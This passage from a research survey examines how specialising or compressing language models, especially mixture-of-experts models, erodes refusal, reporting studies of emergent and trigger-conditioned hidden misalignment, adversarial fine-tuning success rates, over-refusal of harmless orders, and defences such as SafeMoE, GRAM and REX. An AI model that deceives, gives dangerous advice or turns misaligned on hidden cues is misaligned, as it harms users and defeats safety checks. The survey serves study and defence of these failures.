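The second column suggests that losing particular experts is not the main cause. In models that do not rescale the weights to sum to 1, using fewer experts also weakens their combined contribution to the hidden state. Weakening that contribution without removing any expert was enough to increase harmful answers in all three affected models. When the researchers removed experts but restored the lost weight, the increase remained only in Qwen1.5-MoE. A model reduced to a subset of its experts might avoid the problem, because the router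 would still choose the usual number for each token from those that remain.

Most of the damage occurred at the start of a response. Of the 101 answers from Qwen1.5-MoE that became harmful, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, the rise in harmful answers shrank to 1.3 points or less in the three affected models. This remedy is impossible if the other experts have been deleted. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression with Mixture-of-Expert Models*, a 2026 workshop paper that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite, found that permanent compression also weakens safety, though it did not study subsets chosen by domain.

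A developer could measure the missing case without much difficulty by sending the same harmful requests to the full model, a legal subset and random subsets of the same size. Some requests would be about law and others would come from fields the legal subset was not meant to serve. The developer could use harmless questions that sound dangerous to check whether the legal subset was refusing more of everything. When a subset answered a request that the full model had refused, the developer would also have to check whether the answer contained anything usable.

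## What specialising a model does to its safety training

Most specialised models start as general models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests. Further training on medical, legal or financial text can damage this safety behaviour in two ways. The first is erosion, where the model begins to answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Even harmless training data can cause this. The second is emergent misalignment, where the model gives deceptive, hostile or dangerous answers to innocent questions outside its new field. This can happen after training on examples that share one narrow fault, such as insecure code.

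### Why harmless data weakens refusal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened models' safety behaviour, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

Fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable but does nothing to preserve behaviour that the examples don't show. If a medical dataset contains only questions with helpful answers, the training doesn't penalise the model for forgetting how to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations for why refusal is so easy to lose. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of a response, and training on responses that all start by answering would counteract that effect. Safety may also depend on a small share of the parameters, which domain training can change by accident.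 According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), refusal lasts longer when the original safety examples are less similar to the later training data.

A mixture-of-experts model has an additional weak point in its router. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,500 harmless examples and tracked how the routers handled harmful requests. As training went on, the routing moved further from the original and harmful answers became more common. This correlation alone doesn't show that the routing changes caused the increase, since fine-tuning also changed other parts of the models.

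### How much refusal specialists lose

Measured losses of safety range from none to nearly total. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), fine-tuning a general model on legal data raised the average success rate of attacks from 18.8% to 21.7%, while its general abilities stayed about the same. A simple test can miss the damage. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model answered none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but an automated attack that searches for adversarial text succeeded 31% of the time.

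Training on mathematics or code can also make a model less safe. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5 models became less safe after training on reasoning examples with no harmful content. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that models lose more safety the longer they are trained. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on harmful data, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to nearly 100% within 20 passes through the data. The rate also rose with training on mathematics and code, but by less.

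The largest comparison of medical models, however, found no general decline in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested how 72 models in simulated control of a hospital robot responded to 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. It compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, and seven of the 14 violated medical ethics less often. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models were safer than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion parameters and safer with 27 billion.

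This result is less reassuring than it looks. Many of the medical models descend from Llama, and models of that family violated medical ethics in 81% of the tests on average. Models that already carry out most harmful orders have few refusals for specialisation to remove.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) also found no consistent effect on safety. Fine-tuning preserved, weakened or improved it depending on the base model and the training method, with Gemma losing safety in all 11 categories of harm and Llama changing least. Some of this variation may come from the tests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions can change with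 the choice of benchmark or of the model that judges the answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a specialised model has kept its safety training, or use another model's results to predict how much it has lost.

Besides refusing generally harmful requests, a specialist model needs to refuse requests that are unethical in its field. *TRIDENT* (2025) tested models on such requests in finance, medicine and law, and several models specialised in law and finance had the lowest safety scores. The legal models often treated an unethical request as a question from a client and offered workarounds or a litigation strategy. The paper compared different models, not the same model before and after specialising, so it doesn't prove that specialising caused the problem. But this behaviour seems easy to learn from text in which lawyers help their clients.

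### A narrow fault with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The resulting model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

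Two controls suggest that the concealed fault caused this, rather than the programming. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). The rate depends heavily on the questions. The often quoted 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards, and the rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026).

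Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully harmless behaviour. The effect is the difference

$$\Delta = S_{\text{secure}} - S_{\text{insecure}},$$

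which removes whatever damage any fine-tuning on code would do. GPT-4o showed a clear effect. Among the open models, the five below showed one in at least one of two runs, and the other seven showed none.

| Model | Design | Total parameters | $\Delta$, first run | $\Delta$, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mixture of experts | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture of experts | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
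| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Mixture of experts | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Mixture of experts | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

So mixture-of-experts models can be affected too, and the only two open models with a significant effect in both runs are of this kind. The design isn't necessarily the cause, because two other mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, showed no such effect. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the pattern to size, which correlates with the effect at 0.67. But every open model above 200 billion parameters in their comparison is a mixture of experts, so the experiment can't fully separate size from design. If size does matter, the relevant measure seems to be stored rather than active parameters, because Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion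 parameters for each token but showed the effect more consistently than the dense Llama model with 70 billion.

Other results contradict the idea of a size threshold that would have favoured small specialists. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured the rise in bad behaviour as a fraction of the largest rise possible. Bad behaviour rose more in Gemma-3-4B (0.217) and Qwen3-8B (0.236) than in the larger Qwen3-32B (0.197), Gemma-4-31B (0.079) and Qwen3.8-27B (almost zero).

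The subject of the training examples probably explains part of the disagreement. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set produced broad misalignment, and more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a developer is more likely to overlook them. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 scored worse on their benchmark, including the small ones. That benchmark overlaps with the training, since both concern people's safety. The increase in untruthfulness in 7 of the 12 is better evidence that misalignment had spread beyond the training subject.

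### Why the fault spreads

The leading explanation is that a language model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that training on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. A character who would harm a user in one way would probably do so in others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models by looking for internal features that fine-tuning had amplified. Several of these features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting the features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. The features also matched web texts about villains and domination.

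There may be more than one such character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a model trained on insecure code and extracted the direction in its hidden states associated with misalignment. When the same original model was instead trained on bad medical advice, removing the insecure-code direction made its behaviour worse, but removing its own misalignment direction helped. A tool that detects or repairs misalignment in a coding specialist might therefore fail on a medical one.

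The location of misalignment within a model also matters for specialised experts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a dense model. Replacing the contributions of five attention heads (separate units within the attention step) with those of the original model reduced the bad behaviour in each version. If misalignment is also located in the shared attention layers of a mixture-of-experts model, sending medical questions to medical experts would not stop it from affecting answers on other subjects, though nobody seems to have tested this.

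A fault can also stay confined to the domain it was trained in. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained all the parameters of a Qwen2.5 model on insecure code, and only 0.12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Many of its answers were incoherent by the end of training, but the misalignment rate was just as low earlier, when most answers were still normal prose. This result comes from a single training run.

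The premise that a narrow model fails only narrowly therefore does not hold in general. A fine-tuned specialist still contains the general model it came from, and training on narrow data can change how that model behaves everywhere. The controls with secure code give the premise some support, because correct examples did not cause emergent misalignment. A firm with clean data mainly has to worry about erosion, but few firms can be sure that thousands of legal or medical answers contain no pattern of careless advice.

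### Keeping the routing in place

Kim and colleagues designed a defence for mixture-of-experts models, SafeMoE, which tries to keep harmful requests on their original routes. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the original router gives to expert $i$ at the last token of a harmful request, and $q_i$ the probability after fine-tuning. The drift in one layer is

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

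Router drift is zero when the original and new routers assign the same probabilities to the experts. With two experts and original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a change to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a drift of 0.19, and a swap to 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.83. Drift rises most when the new router assigns low probabilities to experts that had high probabilities under the original router.

Before training, the developer records the original routing for 100 harmful requests. During fine-tuning, a few extra steps after each pass through the domain data adjust the model to reduce its average drift from the recorded routing across layers. These steps don't require the model to answer the harmful requests.

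Kim and colleagues tested SafeMoE on models fine-tuned to summarise dialogues, using 5,000 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. They compared it with the simpler remedy of adding examples of safe responses to the training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning alone | Safe examples added | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
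| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |

Both remedies added about 2% to training time on OLMoE, and SafeMoE lowered the summarising score by at most one point. In five larger models fine-tuned on 500 purely harmful examples, unsafe answers rose to between 67% and 84% without a defence and stayed between 2% and 8% with SafeMoE. The method also worked when fine-tuning changed all of OLMoE's parameters, including the experts. Correcting the routing restored most of the refusals, which is better evidence that routing matters than the earlier correlation.

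These tests simulate an attack, with harmful examples making up either 9% or all of the data. A hospital training on clean data would lose less safety to begin with, so SafeMoE would have less to restore. The main measures also leave out refusals of harmless requests, which rose sharply in some of the repairs that Liang and colleagues studied. SafeMoE also preserves any faults in the original routing. If a disguised harmful request already reached experts that answered it, there is no reason to expect SafeMoE to change that, whereas RASA retrains those experts. If a developer keeps only a subset of the experts, the original routes to the removed experts can't be preserved.

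### Mixing in good examples

Any developer can add safety data to domain training without access to the router. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) shows theoretically that safety examples limit the loss of safety during domain training, though with a trade-off against capability. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, adding safety data cut unsafe answers by about three-quarters in Qwen1.5-MoE but only by a quarter in OLMoE. BAR's mathematics expert also became much safer when its training included general examples.

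Mixing ordinary chat into the training data can also suppress emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half ordinary chat and half risky financial, sporting or medical advice. Only one showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers.

But the fault may only be hidden. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless chat. They then asked the models ordinary questions with and without a system prompt to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples from training. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the questions with the prompt and fewer than 0.4% without it. Even 5% insecure code caused some misalignment with the prompt. Training the model on up to 10,000 good examples afterwards did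 not remove the effect, which also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a mixture-of-experts model.

In a fish-themed version of the experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. If a seafood company had deployed a specialist model with this flaw, its customers would have encountered misaligned answers that a test with general questions would have missed.

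Stopping training early avoids some of the misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, models had learned on average 93% of the task before misalignment became statistically detectable. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point after 8 of 40 steps. But misalignment may be present before it is detectable, and finding when to stop requires a comparison model trained on good examples. When models were trained to give reckless medical advice, none could keep 90% of the task performance and stay aligned, because the task itself was the harmful behaviour.

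Other defences reduce performance more. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalises changes to the parts of the hidden state that carry refusal. After fine-tuning on just 10 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 70.5% of the requests in one test set, but with less than 1% when this defence was used. With the defence, its accuracy on GSM8k was 67%, compared with 76% with ordinary fine-tuning.

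Developers can also repair a model after training. Chhabra and colleagues take the average difference between the original model's hidden states for harmful and harmless requests and write this "refusal direction" into the specialist's weights. An early version of the method cut the success rate of the adversarial attack on the medical Llama-2 model from 31% to 4%. Using the specialist's own refusal direction cut it only to 25%, so the repair works best when the developer still has the original model.

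### A family of ten

A company that replaces one generalist with ten specialists has to protect and check refusal in each one. Protection takes little extra computing if defences add about 2% to each training run. Checks are harder to share, because three of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed emergent misalignment in one run and not in the other. A specialist's passing its tests is therefore weak evidence about the next version trained on the same data. When the company adapts all ten specialists again from a better general model, it has to repeat all ten checks.

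The chance of a lapse also adds up. Suppose that the work on each specialist leaves a serious safety fault undetected 5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of the ten has such a fault is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The 5% figure is invented. A generalist can also have undetected faults, and these would reach every user instead of only the users in one field. But a dispatcher can send a harmful request to the wrong specialist, and someone looking for a weak specialist can try all ten.

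This work is often split between companies. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that take models others have fine-tuned from public collections, often with incomplete information about the fine-tuning, and use them without repeating the original safety training. The hospital may assume that the supplier tested refusal, while the supplier assumes that the developer of the general model did. Even if those tests were done, they may have been run on a different version from the one in use.

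Some of the work can be standardised. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model to follow written safety policies, which avoids the need to collect large sets of examples for each field. It made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers safer in medicine, law and finance with little loss of ability. Someone still has to write a policy for each field and test the result. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) automates part of the checking with an agent that compares a fine-tuned model with its original, examines the training data and rates the risk from 0 to 10. A supplier that trained on patient records may be unable to share them for such an audit.

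### Confining a specialist to its task

A developer might reply that none of this matters much if the specialist can only do its job. An input filter could reject everything outside the model's subject, and the surrounding software could give the model only the tools it needs. Microsoft does something similar by letting its cybersecurity model run only inside MDASH.

The reply is convincing for narrow, mechanical jobs. If a model extracts dates from forms and the software accepts only dates, the software will block any text about world domination, although the model could still return the wrong date. In *TRIDENT*, models built to filter requests also rejected unethical ones in law, finance and medicine more reliably than the specialised models did.

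Confinement does much less for advice and decisions, because many harmful requests fall within the specialist's own subject. The robots in Nakao and Takemoto's simulation had only 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. Those skills were enough to carry out harmful orders, such as giving one patient the medicine labelled for another. On average, the 72 models tested violated medical ethics in 54% of the tests. Among the 17 worst models, a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the rate only from 90% to 85%. It also made one medical model, MedGemma-4B, refuse 96% of harmless orders, up from 7%.

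A topic filter may even let through the requests that are more likely to bring out misalignment. It blocks unrelated questions, where emergent misalignment first attracted attention, but allows requests that resemble the training data, where Dubiński and colleagues found that hidden misalignment reappears. They tested innocent questions containing cues from the training data, not a specialist model's real workload, so the size of this risk in practice is unknown. Even so, restricting a model's topics is a poor substitute for restricting what its output can do, since a contract assistant limited to contracts can still help a client use one to defraud someone.

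## Keeping hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to, and the model may then output any hazardous knowledge it still contains. Some researchers therefore try to control what knowledge a model contains as well as how it behaves. They want to collect knowledge of subjects such as virology in parts of the model that a developer can delete. The public would get a version without those parts, while a vaccine laboratory could use the whole model.

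### Suppressed, removed or never learned

A model may be unable to explain how to grow a dangerous virus because the knowledge is suppressed, because a developer removed it, or because the model never learned it.

Suppressed knowledge is still in the parameters, but the model doesn't use it in its answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the view that safety fine-tuning often works this way, as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. Unlearning methods, which train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, often suppress knowledge too. RMU, a common one, pushes the hidden states for hazardous text in a random direction, which makes them much less useful to later layers.

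Removed knowledge was in parameters that the developer has since deleted, as with FlexOlmo's news expert.

A model won't learn information that is missing from its training text and that it can't infer from the rest. Developers can aim for this with data filtering, by finding hazardous documents and leaving them out of pretraining.

Further training can distinguish these three cases, but asking the model questions can't, since it would answer badly in all of them. Suppressed knowledge tends to return after a little fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated text, while a model that never learned a subject has to learn it from the beginning. Researchers therefore measure how much training it takes to restore an ability, and they compare other methods against data filtering.

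### What filtering achieves and what it costs

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering as a safeguard for models that anyone can download. Filtering made its 6.9-billion-parameter model ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining did, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The survey reports that filtered models of this size were still resistant after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

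Extra training can strengthen the protection that filtering provides. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and added training steps that made medical knowledge harder to acquire. They then fine-tuned their models on medical papers. To match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

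Both methods produce a single capability profile, the set of abilities that a version of a model is meant to have. A developer who wants one version with virology, one with cybersecurity and one with neither must pretrain three models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes separate filtered models as the gold standard for controlling access, but far too expensive for the largest models. Removable parts are meant to provide several profiles from one training run.

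### Choosing which parameters learn from which text

When a model trains on a piece of text, the software computes a gradient, which indicates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. Normally all the parameters can change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that depend on the text and block or weaken the gradient in chosen parts of the network. With these masks, a developer can limit updates from virology papers to one region of the model, then delete that region after training.

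Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer for the hazardous subject. During training, the treatment of a text depends on its label:

- *Hazardous:* the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
- *Harmless:* the software sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
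- *Unclear:* the whole model predicts and learns as usual.

In its simplest form, the update for hazardous text is

$$\theta_{\text{reserved}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{reserved}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rest}},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it. With SGTM, the labelled documents have already made the reserved parameters good at the subject, so an unlabelled document on the same subject mostly changes those parameters too, an effect researchers call absorption.

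Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from small models trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the model. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. A language is probably also an easy case, as Arabic was in Command A+.

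Biology is a harder test. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using the site's automatic topic labels, and removed biology. They then fine-tuned it on data that was half biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
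| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. To relearn the subject, the SGTM model needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had originally seen, which is close to learning it from scratch. RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. SGTM needs about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. Part of its resistance to relearning may come from being a slightly weaker model overall, since its lead over the milder filter disappeared late in fine-tuning when the two models started with equal general ability.

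### A core and a module for each domain

GRAM, the method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, gives each hazardous domain a separate module. It works in four steps.

1. *Build the layers.* Each layer has a core feed-forward network of about the usual size and a much smaller one, the module, for each hazardous domain.

2. *Train on general text.* The core and the shared parameters process the text and learn from it. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also takes part, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

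3. *Train on labelled domain text.* The core and the module for that domain process the text together. The module always learns from it. The core and shared parameters learn only half the time, which limits how much of the domain they pick up.

4. *Deliver a profile.* The developer switches off the modules that a user shouldn't have, or deletes them from the copy the user receives.

The output of a layer is

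$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

GRAM has no learned router, so it is not a mixture-of-experts model in the usual sense. Data labels determine which module is used during training, and the developer chooses which modules are active at delivery. Every token in a given version passes through the same modules, so no wording of a request can switch on a module that the developer has switched off. The EMO paper proposes switching off groups of experts for a similar purpose, but those groups emerge during training, whereas GRAM's modules have assigned subjects.

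### Measuring what a module holds

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything. For a given kind of text, they find the training step at which the ordinary model reached the same prediction error. They divide it by the step that corresponds to the ordinary model's final error:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{step at which the ordinary model had this error}}{\text{step for the ordinary model's final error}}.$$

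Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology papers is 2.63 at step 6,000 and 2.50 at the end. If another model has an error of 2.63 with its virology module switched off, its compute ratio is 0.6, because the ordinary model reached the same error after 60% of its training. That error is only 5% higher than the ordinary model's final error, but the ordinary model took the last 40% of its training to close the gap.

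The ideal value is at least 1 for the abilities a version should have and 0 for the others. Even perfect filtering of the training data doesn't reach 0, because a model that has never seen a virology paper still learns grammar, scientific style and some biology from other text. It is therefore more useful to compare the version with a model trained on filtered data than with 0.

The first test used two million simple children's stories, with four of the 48 topics treated as "hazardous". The table gives average compute ratios for models with about 26 million parameters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method, and DEMix is the older design with a separate expert for each domain.

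| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely reversed the unlearning. DEMix did badly at everything because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the training text.

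In one example, GRAM continues a story about a boy called Samuel, who wakes to a whirring sound outside his house. With the module for alien encounters switched on, Samuel meets a small, glowing alien. When the module is off, he finds tiny robots working in the fields, so the story still fits the opening but has no aliens.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, made up of web pages, program code and scientific papers. It was also trained on about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had a module of 49 million parameters.

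Roland and colleagues compared five profiles, one with no module and four with a single module each. GRAM and filtering performed about equally well on general text, on the domains kept and on the domains removed. Filtering required five training runs, while GRAM used the compute of a single run. With its module on, GRAM reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, so isolating the subject barely reduced performance.

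A simpler method, which trains a model on general text only and then adds a LoRA adapter for each domain, did about as well. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were active at once, while GRAM's modules did not. Four modules that combine freely give 16 possible profiles, and a developer might have to test each one.

In the recovery test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from a removed domain, repeating them up to 200 times, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, and fine-tuning again reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning. But 0.5 million tokens is little more than 1% of the text the ordinary model had seen in each domain. Roland and colleagues describe the test as simulating a limited adversary, and expect that much more data would partly restore the ability even in filtered models. The Wikipedia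 test, which continued until biology had fully recovered, is better evidence of how the methods would hold up against a determined adversary.

They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the domain to keep. In larger models, filtering left a wider gap between the domains kept and those removed, and GRAM's results closely matched those of filtering. They suggest this is because small models mostly improve at general language, which can be learned from any text, while larger ones also learn domain-specific facts. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and a change in the training procedure made GRAM's virology result at 5 billion parameters unusually high.

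Resistance to recovery also grew with model size, but partly because the fine-tuning sample stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the training text grew. The sample was about a fifth of the text in each domain for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half of the labels when training a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general, and its compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.85. GRAM let all its modules learn from the unlabelled text and reached 0.60, though it did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). This result reproduces the absorption that Shilov and colleagues had found, using realistic subjects.

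These GRAM models have only been pretrained. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation. BAR gives a reason for doubt, because its reinforcement learning on mathematics worked only when the shared parameters could change.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to begin at pretraining, so they can't be applied to models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method that starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, and tests it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

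1. *Copy the relevant experts.* For each expert, the researchers measure how often the router picks it for hazardous text and subtract how often it does so for general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference and weaken the originals.

2. *Separate the two kinds of text.* In further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. Attention and other shared parameters stay fixed.

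3. *Excise and clean up.* The researchers delete the new experts from the public version but keep a copy. They then apply a light form of RMU to the experts that remain.

4. *Fine-tune the whole and cut again.* They put the new experts back, fine-tune the complete model on ordinary instructions, and delete the new experts once more before release.

"Relocation" overstates some of this. In four of the six experiments, including the one with Qwen3.5 and biology, the researchers left the new experts as copies of the originals, apart from a little random noise. Knowledge moved only in the sense that the originals weakened and the router learned to select the copies over them.

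The main test is WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2%, and the public version made with REX scored 32.4%. Guessing would score 25%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX version rose to 42.8%. The same fine-tuning raised the score for RMU alone, the strongest competing method, from 44.1% to 78.3%. On the corresponding cybersecurity questions, the REX version stayed at about 28%, while the best competing method ended at 40.6%.

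### How much excision contributes

REX combines excision with unlearning, and Jin and colleagues report enough intermediate results to separate the effects of the two. The figures are percent accuracy on WMDP-Bio. "Clean-up alone" means the same light RMU applied to the original model, a setup slightly different from the rival version above.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
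| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Excision alone | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Clean-up alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Excision and clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Clean-up alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Excision and clean-up, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Excision and clean-up, fine-tuning with the new experts attached, then excision again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Before fine-tuning, most of the removal comes from the unlearning clean-up. REX lowers Qwen3.5's score by 50.8 points. Excision lowers it by 20.3 points when it comes first, but adds only 9.2 points to the drop from the clean-up alone. Excision therefore accounts for 18% to 40% of the total drop, depending on which step is counted first. The range is 7% to 36% for Intern-S2 and 19% to 33% for Gemma 4.

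The paper's abstract says that excision lowers Qwen3.5's score by 48.4 points, which is the difference between the cleaned-up model with the new experts attached (80.8%) and without them (32.4%). The new experts can therefore restore nearly all the lost answers. But much of the knowledge was also in the old parts, which could answer many of the questions until RMU suppressed them, so excision alone left the score at 62.9%.

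Excision matters more after fine-tuning. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the public version of Qwen3.5 directly, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its score after excision alone. Intern-S2 also returned to its excision-only score. In these two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the clean-up but not the excision, as one would expect if the clean-up suppressed knowledge and the excision removed it. Gemma 4, however, kept part of the benefit of its clean-up.

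The headline figure of 42.8% therefore depends on who does the fine-tuning. A developer who still has the new experts can attach them during fine-tuning, let them absorb whatever the model relearns about biology, and then delete them again. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them, so 63.0% is a better guide to what that person could recover with ordinary fine-tuning. That is still lower than the 78.8% for clean-up alone, but it leaves about two-thirds of the original model's margin above chance.

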